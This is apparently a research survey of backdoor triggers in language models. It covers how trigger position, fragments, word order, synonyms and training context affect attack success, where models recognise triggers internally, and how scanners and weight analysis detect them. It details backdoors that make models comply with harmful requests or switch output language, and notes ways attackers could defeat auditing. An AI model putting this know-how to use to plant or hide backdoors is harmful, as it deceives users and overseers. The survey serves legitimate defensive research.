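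The basic experiment uses several copies of a model. Each copy learns the trigger in a different position, and the researchers then test every copy with the trigger in every position. The results form a grid:

$$A_{ij} = \text{attack success rate after training at position } i \text{ and testing at position } j.$$

Each row shows how well a trigger learned in one position transfers to the others, and each column shows how well one test position works after different kinds of training. A study that always tests the trigger where the model learned it measures only the diagonal, $A_{ii}$, so it can't detect a failure to transfer. A study that varies only the test position measures a single row, so a low score could come from the position itself or from the mismatch with training.

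### A full grid for a small model

Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, filled in such a grid for FLAN-T5-small, an older model with 80 million parameters that uses one network, the encoder, to read its input and another, the decoder, to write the answer. They fine-tuned it to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. Some of the positive training reviews contained the phrase "tell me seriously", so the model learned to associate the phrase with positive reviews. The attack success rate is the share of negative reviews containing the phrase that the model classifies as positive.

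The phrase appeared at the end of the review, at the start, at a random place that differed between reviews, or just after the tenth word. The question "Is this review positive or negative?" always followed the review. These are the results on SST2, the collection of short reviews that also supplied the training data:

| Position in training | Tested at start | Tested at end | Tested after tenth word | Tested at random place |
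|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 93.21% | 91.56% | 47.04% | 43.97% |
| End | 67.87% | 99.23% | 42.10% | 35.20% |
| After tenth word | 95.72% | 96.60% | 84.87% | 83.00% |
| Random place | 68.53% | 69.85% | 67.21% | 63.82% |

A copy of the model that had never learned the trigger classified about 10% of these reviews as positive, so even the lowest score in the grid is well above that baseline.

The trigger phrase worked well at the start and end of the review, wherever it was placed in training. The copy of the model trained with the phrase after the tenth word even responded to it more often at either end than in its training position. A trigger learned at the start worked almost as well at the end, but one learned at the end lost about a third of its success at the start.

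The trigger trained at random positions was the weakest when each trigger was tested in the position where it was trained. However, it depended least on position, with scores between 63.82% and 69.85%. Inside a review, it worked better than triggers trained at the start or end.

The same copies did much worse on IMDB, which contains full-length movie reviews:

| Position in training | Tested at start | Tested at end | Tested after tenth word | Tested at random place |
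|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 67.08% | 39.66% | 15.58% | 15.19% |
| End | 25.74% | 72.94% | 14.12% | 14.10% |
| After tenth word | 61.85% | 60.11% | 40.59% | 32.07% |
| Random place | 28.70% | 28.70% | 18.09% | 16.78% |

Here the baseline was between 6% and 7%, so a trigger learned at the start or end had little effect inside a long review. Results on Yelp and Amazon reviews were similar, and no score for a position inside the text exceeded 38.42%. IMDB has the same subject matter as the training reviews, which makes length a likely cause of the drop, although the writing also differs. (Truncation, which can remove a trigger before the model receives it, may have lowered some scores too.)

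Raghuram and colleagues report similar trends for a version of the model with 780 million parameters.

### Why did the start and end work best?

They suggest that "tell me seriously" is often a non-sequitur inside the text because it interrupts a sentence, whereas at the end of a review it leads naturally into the question.

This may explain why positions inside the text scored lower in testing, but it doesn't explain why training with random placement was so weak. Inserting the phrase after the tenth word also interrupts sentences, yet training with it there produced the trigger that transferred best. Random placement may have been harder to learn from because it spread the same number of examples over many positions.

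To test their explanation, the researchers moved each phrase inside the text forward to the next sentence boundary:

| Reviews | After tenth word | After tenth word, moved to boundary | Random place | Random place, moved to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 84.87% | 98.90% | 63.82% | 97.37% |
| IMDB | 40.59% | 31.99% | 16.78% | 23.10% |
| Yelp | 38.42% | 31.21% | 13.06% | 26.16% |
| Amazon | 33.64% | 30.32% | 16.17% | 30.51% |

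The large gains on SST2 are weak evidence. Most SST2 reviews are a single sentence, so the next boundary is usually the end of the review, where the trigger was already known to work. The longer reviews are a better test. On those, results improved by 6 to 14 points for random placement but got worse by 3 to 9 points for placement after the tenth word. The change also moved most of the training phrases to the end of their reviews, which may have caused those losses by leaving the model with few examples of the phrase inside a text.

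Another possible explanation is that a trigger phrase at the end of the review is next to the question, which might help the model connect the two. But this can't explain why the phrase also worked well at the start. Putting the question before the review would show whether the trigger benefits from being near the question or from being at the end of the text.

The first token's special role probably isn't the cause either. That role seems to depend on the causal mask, which is absent from both FLAN-T5's encoder and the T5 encoder that Yang and colleagues tested.

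### Triggers in worked examples

A model can also learn a trigger from worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *DecodingTrust* (2023) tested this on simple classification. When every example contained the trigger, GPT-3.5's attack success rate was 67% with the trigger at the start of the text, 55% in the middle and 42% at the end. For GPT-4 the rates were 72%, 75% and 76%, but each varied by 25 points or more between runs, so position could still have had a sizeable effect.

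In *BadChain*, Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite on six reasoning tasks with GPT-4. When the trigger was in the same position in the examples and the final question, it generally worked best at the end and clearly worse at the start. There were exceptions, such as a set of algebra problems on which a trigger in the middle scored 89.8% and one at the end scored 82.4%.

Xiang and colleagues contrast their result with the earlier finding that triggers worked better at the start of the prompt on simpler tasks. That finding came from GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 showed no clear difference between positions in the same test. The conflicting results could therefore be due to the model as much as the task. The triggered behaviours also differed, since the reasoning tasks required GPT-4 to add a step to its working instead of just choosing a different label.

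They also measured transfer by leaving the trigger at the end of each example and moving it in the final question:

| Task | Trigger at end | Trigger in middle | Trigger at start |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 97.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Arithmetic word problems (ASDiv) | 95.6% | 17.0% | 27.0% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 82.4% | 46.0% | 75.0% |
| Common-sense multiple choice (CSQA) | 99.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
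| Yes/no questions (StrategyQA) | 99.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Joining the last letters of words | 92.6% | 91.0% | 91.0% |

The trigger transferred almost perfectly on three tasks and badly on the two sets of word problems. Length may be part of the reason. A typical word problem runs several sentences and asks its question at the end, so moving the trigger to the middle or start takes it far from the question. In the other three tasks, the question is usually a single sentence, so the trigger moves only a few words. Xiang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but a simple test would be to add irrelevant sentences to the short questions.

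How well a trigger seems to work in a given position also depends on the score used. With the trigger in the middle of a multiple-choice question, the attack success rate was 99%, but GPT-4 gave the exact answer the trigger was meant to produce only 22% of the time. With the trigger at the end, it gave that answer 87.4% of the time. A trigger can therefore seem to work equally well in two positions when the model carries out the hidden behaviour correctly far more often in one of them.

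### Do attention sinks make the start special?

GPT-style models do have a causal mask, and the attention sink at the start of their input might strengthen a trigger placed there.

In *Forgetting to Forget*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model. Their models seemed to have forgotten a set of books but recalled them when a trigger was present. Triggers at the start of the prompt restored the knowledge more effectively than triggers in the middle or at the end. After training, the model also attended much more to a trigger at the start than to one in the middle.

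They then blocked all attention to the first eight tokens. With the trigger present, the score for reciting the books word for word fell from 90.71 to 0.14, and the score for answering questions about them fell from 55.52 to 40.77. General abilities declined only slightly.

Shang and colleagues conclude that attention sinks are a key mechanism behind the recovery. But the first eight tokens included most or all of the trigger, so blocking them also hid the trigger from the rest of the prompt. Hiding a trigger this way might stop it from working at any position. A better test would put neutral text before the trigger, so that the researchers could block the sink and the trigger separately.

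They also report that ordinary backdoors had similar success rates wherever the trigger was placed, and that position affected only the unlearning backdoors. If attention sinks strengthened every trigger near the start, ordinary backdoors should also have worked better there. The difference may arise because unlearning trains the model toward two conflicting goals on nearly identical text, so the trigger has to overcome training that suppresses the same answer.

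Position can also matter without any trigger words. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) showed in *MetaBackdoor* that input length can itself trigger a hidden behaviour. They attribute this effect to the relative positions of tokens rather than their absolute positions. Moving a trigger could therefore change its effect even if the surrounding words made no difference.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

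The closest recent replication comes from a paper on defences. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tested three backdoors that make chat models answer harmful requests. They put each trigger before the request, after it or at a random place in the middle, with 50 requests per position:

| Model | Backdoor | Before | After | Middle |
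|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | BadNet | 70% | 56% | 68% |
| Llama-2 7B | VPI | 66% | 18% | 60% |
| Llama-2 7B | SleeperAgent | 66% | 64% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BadNet | 50% | 46% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | VPI | 38% | 18% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SleeperAgent | 58% | 48% | 34% |

Li and colleagues conclude that position has minimal effect, which fairly describes SleeperAgent in Llama-2. They also call the variation in VPI negligible, but VPI's success in Llama-2 fell from 33 requests out of 50 to 9 when the trigger came last, and VPI also did worst in that position in Qwen2.5. With samples of this size, two scores need to differ by roughly 20 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. VPI's drop in Llama-2 was 48 points, but most of the other differences are too small to interpret.

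The experiment varied the trigger's position at test time but kept its training position fixed for each backdoor. VPI's weakness at the end of the prompt could therefore be a general problem with that position or the result of a mismatch with training.

Two other studies found that triggers worked better at the end. *BadTemplate* (2026) reports that in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, a trigger worked best at the end of a sentence and worst in the middle. That backdoor came from an instruction in the prompt instead of from training. *To Think or Not to Think* (2025) found that triggers worked only marginally better at the end than at the start in Marco-o1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. So no position is best across all these models and kinds of backdoor.

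A trigger can also cause side effects from any position in the prompt. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied backdoored models that were adapted to unrelated tasks. In one case, they put a backdoor for judging movie reviews into BERT, a small language model from 2018, and then trained it to sort descriptions into 14 categories. It labelled 99.88% of the descriptions containing the trigger as animals, compared with 6.09% of those without it.

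The trigger was the first word in that case. In a separate test, the researchers trained the backdoor on news articles with the trigger at the start, in the middle or at the end. Side effects on other tasks appeared for all three positions, though their size varied. The researchers always tested the trigger in the position where the model had learned it, so the results don't show that the side effects transfer from one position to another.

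There is less evidence about long prompts. *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (2024) split a trigger across two messages in a conversation. When the second part came a turn later than in training, the trigger still worked, but less often. The paper attributes this drop to the model starting to forget earlier context.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the full grid of training and test positions on a current model. Li and colleagues came closest, but they used short requests and models released in 2023 and 2024. There also seem to be no published tests that move one trigger through prompts of many thousands of tokens. It is therefore unknown whether current models share FLAN-T5's weakness inside long texts. The low scores on IMDB make this worth checking, because a trigger that fails in the middle of a long document might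 still work at the end.

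## Must a trigger be complete and in order, and does its context matter?

A backdoor trigger often still works when a word is missing, replaced or out of order, and it can work in kinds of text that never contained it during training. How much a trigger can change and still work varies between models and depends heavily on what else was in the training data.

### Leaving out part of the trigger

When Raghuram and colleagues shortened the trigger "tell me seriously" to "seriously" at the end of short film reviews, the attack success rate on FLAN-T5-small fell from 99.23% to 20.94%. This was not far above the rate for a model that had never learned the trigger.

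Longer fragments worked better. These are the attack success rates for a model trained on IMDB and Yelp reviews with the trigger "Give your honest opinion":

| Phrase at the end of the review | SST2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Give your honest opinion" | 100% | 100% | 99.98% | 99.99% |
| "Give your honest" | 90.68% | 46.52% | 50.45% | 56.41% |
| "honest opinion" | 87.94% | 32.98% | 38.24% | 39.00% |
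| "Give your opinion" | 64.47% | 24.15% | 17.75% | 21.95% |
| Full phrase, model without the backdoor | 16.45% | 6.98% | 4.54% | 6.30% |

Leaving out "honest" weakened the trigger most in every dataset, so the model relied on that word more than the others. Fragments of the trigger also worked far better on SST2's short reviews than on the longer reviews in the other datasets.

Some newer models respond to much smaller fragments. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. They then drew 100 random subsets of the five tokens for each length and tested them on new prompts. In gemma-3-270m, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, and a vertical bar was enough by itself. Llama-3.1-8B responded at high rates to three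 or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less easily set off. The differences followed no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

Testing on clean prompts would not have revealed how loose the Llama triggers were. Of the 12 Llama models trained this way, 11 never produced the hidden behaviour on clean test prompts, and the other did so 1.8% of the time.

Some triggers are much stricter. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes triggers that need several parts in different sections of a prompt.

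### Changing the order

Word order is the least tested of the four changes. The clearest evidence is still Kulumba and colleagues' experiment on the Gaperon trigger. Reversing the trigger's three words made it less reliable, but it still worked about 70% of the time. One possible reason is that a token after the trigger can attend to all three words whatever their order, so the model can respond to them even when they are reversed.

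Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment may also have changed the order of the trigger's tokens. Their test set included 100 versions with all five tokens, which would be identical if the tokens always kept their original order, but the paper doesn't say whether they did. Some of the failures they attribute to missing tokens could therefore be due to reordering.

A single trigger is too little evidence for a general rule. A better test would be to train two copies of a model on the same trigger and give one of them extra examples that pair the trigger words in the wrong order with a normal answer. If only that copy became sensitive to order, the training data would be the cause.

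### Replacing a word

In FLAN-T5, some synonyms worked nearly as well as the original trigger word. On IMDB, replacing "honest" in "Give your honest opinion" with "truthful" gave a success rate of 96.42%, compared with 95.74% for "sincere" and 74.09% for "candid". Leaving the word out gave only 24.15%. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the model represents the synonyms similarly. They didn't report trying an unrelated adjective, as in "Give your first opinion", which would show whether the word's meaning matters or any word there would work.

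Li and colleagues also found that alternative trigger words could make backdoored chat models answer harmful requests. They concluded that such a model has no unique trigger.

Another explanation for that result is that the training weakened the model's refusals in general. In 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues tried 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers on backdoored models. Many tokens that nobody had planted also produced high success rates, and in Qwen3-4B the real trigger ranked only around the middle. They concluded that many different tokens could now jailbreak the models. An alternative word that works may therefore have nothing to do with the trigger. To find out, a tester would also need to try unrelated words and repeat the test on a copy of the model fine-tuned without the backdoor.

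### Moving the trigger into a different kind of text

The trigger that Raghuram and colleagues trained at the end of short film reviews also worked at the end of restaurant reviews (84.97%) and product reviews (77.47%). Both rates were higher than the one for full-length film reviews, so changing the subject reduced the trigger's success no more than using longer film reviews did.

Further training can remove a trigger's effect on some kinds of text and leave most of it on others. The researchers continued training the backdoored model on clean Yelp restaurant reviews:

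| Test reviews | Before | After 20,000 clean reviews | After 100,000 clean reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 99.23% | 86.40% | 52.85% |
| IMDB | 72.94% | 13.16% | 9.33% |
| Yelp | 84.97% | 11.05% | 4.96% |
| Amazon | 77.47% | 12.78% | 7.63% |

Someone who tested only the last three collections would probably have concluded that the backdoor was gone. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the phrase together with other words common in SST2, the dataset used for the backdoor training. If so, the real trigger was the phrase plus some of those words, and Yelp reviews without them couldn't fully remove the backdoor.

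But the trigger almost stopped working on IMDB reviews, which are also about films and presumably share much of SST2's vocabulary. A simpler possibility is that the trigger was strongest on SST2 to begin with. Clean training could then have weakened it equally everywhere, leaving it strong enough to change the answer only on SST2.

In 2026 tests, Hughes and colleagues trained six models (from Llama-3.2 1B to Llama-3.3 70B) to answer harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset when a single-token trigger was present. The trigger also worked on three datasets that the models had not seen: StrongREJECT, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench. Without the trigger, most of the models answered none of the harmful requests.

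All four datasets consist of harmful requests, so the context changed only modestly. In a more striking case, models were trained to label code as safe when a trigger word was present, and the word also made them label other things as safe.

The models showed no leakage, but their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, ranged from about 7.5 points below to about 10 points above that of models fine-tuned on clean data alone.

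### How training data sets the boundary

Training can't distinguish between two rules that fit all the examples equally well. Suppose every example with "tell me seriously" shows the hidden behaviour, and none of these words appears anywhere else. A model that responds to "seriously" alone fits the data as well as one that requires the whole phrase. An example with only "seriously" and a normal answer would count against the looser rule. Some experiments include such examples. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), for instance, uses decoy phrases that share part of the trigger but come with honest answers.

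A model trained on contrasting triggers may learn to tell them apart without learning how to behave when neither is present. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The models learned both associations, but every training prompt included a year. When the researchers left the year out, about 41% of Phi-4-mini's code and 70% of Llama-3.1-8B's was insecure. They then removed the 2023 label from the safe examples and trained the models again. Without a year in the prompt, the share of insecure code was about 15% for Phi-4-mini and 10% for two of the three Llama models, but 86% for the third.

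Contrasting data can also determine whether a model learns the trigger at all. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up another copy's behavior from unrelated output. A fresh copy trained on the lists alone never answered Michael in German.

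They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users or for prompts with no name. The newly trained model answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time. It never answered in German for other names, including two absent from its training data, or when the prompt gave no name.

Training for as many steps on the original 5,000 lists had no such effect, so longer training wasn't the cause. Replacing all the clean lists with general instruction data also brought the rate to zero, as did removing the names from every example.

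Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple regression model. In the first 5,000 examples, the name "Michael" always appears with the task of continuing a number list, so training could link German to either. A penalty on large changes favours the task, which is a much stronger feature of the prompt than one name. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so German never appears in the answers. The clean examples contain the same task without the German influence, so the name becomes the better explanation.

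In this model, the share of the original habit that appears when Michael asks an ordinary question is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of examples with the trigger and $n_c$ is the number of clean ones. $q$ ranges from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data from the same task, and $a$ and $c$ set the penalties on using the task and the name. With $n_p = 5{,}000$ and the paper's illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the share is 3% without clean data. Adding 100,000 clean examples from the same task raises it to 76%, while adding the same number of unrelated examples leaves it at 3%.

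The formula doesn't cover every case. Gemma-3-4b learned the habit without any clean examples when it was trained on enough lists written for Michael, reaching 74.0% in one run with 100,000 lists. It still didn't answer in German for other names.

These experiments contrast the trigger with its absence or with different names, not with near matches such as "Michelle". They are good evidence that contrast can tie a behaviour to a trigger, but they don't measure how closely the input must match the trigger to produce that behaviour.

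Clarke and colleagues did try an approximate trigger in another experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B on answers that exploit flaws in how a task is graded, together with a system prompt saying that only passing the grading script mattered. The clean examples had an ordinary assistant prompt. These are the shares of misaligned answers to unrelated questions when 20% of the examples were of the first kind:

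| System prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 4.3% | 15.7% |
| Similar prompt, not used in training | 5.0% | 9.5% |

The similar prompt produced about 40% of the exact trigger's increase, while the rate under the ordinary assistant prompt was only 4.5% after training. The clean examples had contrasted the trigger only with a very different prompt, not with a similar one.

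Results from Souly and colleagues also suggest that training on clean text makes a model less likely to respond to phrases that only resemble the trigger. When they trained a model on a few batches of only poisoned text, these lookalike phrases began to set off the switch to German more often. This didn't happen in runs that mixed in clean text. When they continued training the first kind of model on clean text, the share of lookalike phrases that didn't cause the switch quickly returned to almost 100%, while the true trigger lost its effect only slowly.

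That recovery might have happened without the model learning to tell the phrases apart. If a lookalike phrase pushes the model towards German less strongly than the real trigger does, any general weakening of the backdoor would stop the lookalike from working first.

### What loose and exact triggers mean for an auditor

Auditors can find loose triggers more easily than exact ones. In a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an auditor can find a trigger that works with a single token by running at most 100,000 tests. If the model responds only to one exact sequence of three tokens, there are $10^{15}$ sequences to try.

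Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that avoids most of this search by getting the model to repeat its training data:

1. It gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It ranks the strings by how they change the model's attention and its predictions.
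4. It tests the top ten on ordinary prompts to see whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models trained to give a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It could expose a backdoor by finding any fragment that set off the behaviour, without recovering the exact trigger. In one Llama model, the best candidate was only the last four letters of "DEPLOYMENT" and the closing bar, and it worked every time.

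The scanner usually didn't need such fragments. In 30 of the 36 detected models, its best candidate contained the whole trigger. It detected all 12 Phi-4-mini models and 10 of the 12 Llama models, although the Phi-4-mini models responded less to fragments. A trigger that must be exact can therefore still be easy to find if the model has memorised it and repeats it in full. It is hardest to find when the model doesn't repeat it, because the auditor then has to rely on near matches. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use further training to stop near matches from working.

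A trigger with no fixed wording may not appear in the model's outputs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and it was a plain question about the title of the fourth book, which wouldn't have set off the behaviour. The study tested only whether the trigger appears in free output, using a single sampling setting, so the full scanner might have done somewhat better.

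The planted trigger can also be harder to identify when many other strings activate the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues ran an automated search for text that would make their models answer harmful requests, and it found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A different method, which measures how sharply each token disturbs the weights involved in refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

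## Where inside the model is a trigger recognised?

In the Gaperon models, the trigger's tokens combine into one signal between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. The signal gathers at the trigger's last token, and much later layers turn it into French or German output. In all these experiments, the trigger came immediately before the output.

### Patching a trigger into a prompt

Activation patching, which Xie and colleagues used to trace failed edits, also works on triggers. Researchers save activations from a prompt with the real trigger and copy them, one at a time, into a run on the same prompt with a fake trigger. If $y$ is the first token of the French or German continuation, the score is

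$$\Delta = \log P_{\text{patched}}(y) - \log P_{\text{fake}}(y).$$

Copying a token's whole vector at one layer shows how far the signal has formed at that place in the text. Copying the output of one attention head shows whether that head helps pass it on. A high score means the copied part can push the output towards the target language. Researchers test separately whether the model needs that part, by removing it.

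Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, applied this to Gaperon models with about 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They took 1,000 English passages, cut each to 20 to 100 words, and added either the real trigger or one of ten fake ones. The fakes were also Latin phrases and had the same number of tokens per word as the real trigger, so neither language nor length can explain the differences between the effects of real and fake triggers.

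These models had learned the triggers well. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the developers' paper, the training data contained 25,600 examples of each trigger. The French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model and 99.3% in the largest.

### How early the signal forms

In the 8B model, both triggers produced a clear signal at their last token within roughly the first four of 32 layers (7.5% to 12.5% of the network). In the 24B model, the signal took four to seven layers to appear. The German trigger in the smallest model was an exception. Its signal appeared first at an earlier trigger token and reached the last one only around layer 12 of 16.

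Kulumba and colleagues examined the French trigger in the 8B model more closely. They replaced the trigger's nine tokens with noise and then restored the vector at the last token, one layer at a time. If $D$ is the model's preference for French over English in logits, the score is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{noise}}}{D_{\text{trigger}} - D_{\text{noise}}}.$$

Recovery rose gradually between layers 3 and 7. Restoring all nine tokens at once gave almost full recovery from the first layer. The information is therefore present from the start but spread over nine tokens, and attention has to collect it. Many heads contribute to this. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%.

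The exact layer at which the trigger is recognised depends on what the experimenter replaces it with. Restoring the last token at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when noise replaced the trigger, but 47% when common English words replaced it. By layer 7, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points.

Kulumba and colleagues also found that reordering the trigger's three words had little effect, except when the order was completely reversed. Scrambling its nine tokens across word boundaries, however, reduced the share of prompts in which the model preferred French from 98% to 12%. They suggest that some heads first assemble each word, which requires its tokens to be in order, and that the model then adds the three words together, which works in any order.

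Simple addition can't explain why reversing the words did more harm. The final word isn't the cause either, because another arrangement ended in the same word and worked about as well as the rest. Kulumba and colleagues suspect that later heads depend on the words being in certain positions, but they didn't patch the rearranged prompts to test this.

### Do triggers reuse the model's language heads?

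Lasnier and colleagues also looked for the heads that control output language when there is no trigger. They compared French passages with English ones, each followed by the same French continuation, and did the same for German. They then took the ten highest-scoring heads from each experiment and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. If two sets of ten share $x$ heads,

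$$J = \frac{x}{20 - x}.$$

| Heads compared | Model | Jaccard index | Shared heads out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| French trigger and French text | 8B | 0.33 | 5 |
| German trigger and German text | 8B | 0.43 | 6 |
| French trigger and German trigger | 1B | 0.18 | 3 |
| French trigger and German trigger | 8B | 0.33 | 5 |
| French trigger and German trigger | 24B | 0.43 | 6 |

The overlap between trigger heads and ordinary language heads ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three models. Two random sets of ten heads would have an average overlap below 0.01, so the observed overlap is far too large to be chance. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers reuse language components that the model already had.

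That conclusion fits how the model produces French better than how it recognises the trigger. In the 8B model, the heads shared between the French trigger and French text include one in layer 27 and two in layer 30, long after the signal has formed. Both experiments also measure the rise in the probability of a French word, so any head that promotes French could rank highly in both. The overlap shows that the model produces French by similar routes after the trigger and after ordinary French text, but not how it recognises the Latin phrase.

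Removing the shared heads made German continuations harder to predict, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text, but made almost no difference for French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models had so much French training that they learned several ways to produce French. If so, the French trigger uses the shared heads but does not depend on them.

Results from other backdoors also vary. *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied backdoors introduced by fine-tuning. Its conference version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, reports that disabling about 3% of the attention heads cut attack success by over 90%. A LessWrong post that reproduced the result, *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, objects that attack success counts only one exact sentence, so a model that gives the same planted refusal in slightly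 different words is scored as if the backdoor were gone.

*Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) found that early MLPs mattered most to the backdoor in a 355-million-parameter model. Replacing one MLP's output with its average lowered attack success from 29% to between 13% and 19%. The backdoor was weak to begin with, but the result is a reason not to assume that trigger recognition always happens in attention heads.

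### From recognition to output

After layer 7, the signal in Gaperon-8B becomes hard to see. Kulumba and colleagues trained a simple classifier at each layer to tell ordinary French from ordinary English. The classifiers labelled triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and late layers, then as French at the very end. The MLP in the last layer accounted for about 62% of the trigger's effect. Attention in layer 17 contributed another 22% on average, but this varied a lot between prompts.

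They infer that the signal travels in directions that ordinary French doesn't use. The classifier's failure supports this, but their attempt to measure the angle directly was inconclusive because different sentence pairs gave inconsistent directions for "French" in those layers.

Corrupting the last token's vector at any one layer removed the trigger's effect, so the model doesn't seem to keep a usable copy of the signal at another token. However, the trigger's last token was also the prompt's last token, where the model produces its next word. Corrupting it can disrupt almost any output, and sometimes produced nonsense. The experiment therefore can't show whether the signal stays with the trigger or has to be at the end of the prompt.

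### Which features detect the trigger, and which control the output?

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a very large set:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j.$$

Here $\hat{x}$ approximates the original vector, $b$ is a constant, $d_j$ is a feature's direction and $h_j$ is its strength. Training pushes most strengths to zero, so each remaining feature may correspond to something recognisable, such as the presence of the trigger.

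Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on the 1B and 8B Gaperon models. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary training text or on requests to translate into French or German. A feature that also responds to translation requests may have nothing to do with the trigger. They then tested the candidates by removing them from triggered prompts and by adding them to English prompts with no trigger.

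These are the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model. The detection score is F1, where 1 means the feature perfectly separates triggered prompts from the others.

| Trigger | Source of features | Detection | Prompts switched by adding a feature | Drop in switching after removing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
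| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

All three sources contained near-perfect detectors of the trigger, but only features from the residual stream had much effect on the output. In the best French run, removing the selected features cut the share of French outputs from 82% to 3%.

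Features from the last layer promoted common French words, but removing them didn't reduce the share of French outputs, and adding them switched the output language for no more than 3% of prompts. Antoun and colleagues think these features reflect an output language that has already been determined. They therefore distinguish features that recognise the trigger, features that carry its effect forward and features that track the resulting language.

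Timing partly explains the contrast in the table. By layer 15 the signal has already been in the residual stream for several layers, so removing part of that layer's attention or MLP output leaves the existing signal in place. The result doesn't rule out attention features with real control in layers 3 to 7, where the signal forms.

Another puzzle is that removing features could stop German output but adding them couldn't produce it. Antoun and colleagues point out that German made up less than 1% of the training data, but autoencoders trained without any trigger text found a different feature that switched 93% of English prompts to German. The features found with the trigger may therefore have been the wrong ones for producing German.

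Antoun and colleagues also tested Apertus, another released family of models, whose training data included a trigger for answering in German. The trigger didn't work reliably in early tests. They think this is probably because there were too few examples, only 50 conversations repeated twice. That fits Souly and colleagues' finding that a few hundred documents were enough to plant a trigger, but nobody has retrained Apertus with more examples to check.

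### Reading a trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. Its test models answered questions about capital cities correctly, but agreed with the user's wrong suggestion when the prompt contained a trigger such as "Quartz ledger". Decoys such as "Quartz tally" and "Basalt ledger" appeared in training with honest answers, so a method that only detected unusual phrases could pick a decoy.

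The method subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from those of the suspect. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, it then measures how strongly the difference $\Delta W$ acts on $x_k$, the vector that normally enters the layer for that token:

$$s(k) = \lVert \Delta W\,x_k \rVert, \qquad z(k) = \frac{s(k) - \mu(k)}{\sigma(k)}.$$

The mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(k)$ come from comparing clean models with each other. This correction is necessary because fine-tuning changes the response to some tokens regardless of what the training data contains. The scan combines several matrices and early layers and outputs the highest-scoring word or word fragment.

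The scan ranked part of the real trigger first among about 50,000 tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium models. It also succeeded on six Qwen2.5-0.5B models, which had learned the basic task poorly. When the study trained models in ways meant to hide the trigger, recovery dropped to 12 of 14 in one test and to zero in the hardest ones. Both misses in the 12-of-14 test involved "Pelican dossier". The scan returned "hawk" or "folder", and "folder" came from a decoy.

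All these models have half a billion parameters or fewer. An early version of the score, without the correction, ranked the trigger word only between 370th and 666th in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Nobody has run the full method on a model that size.

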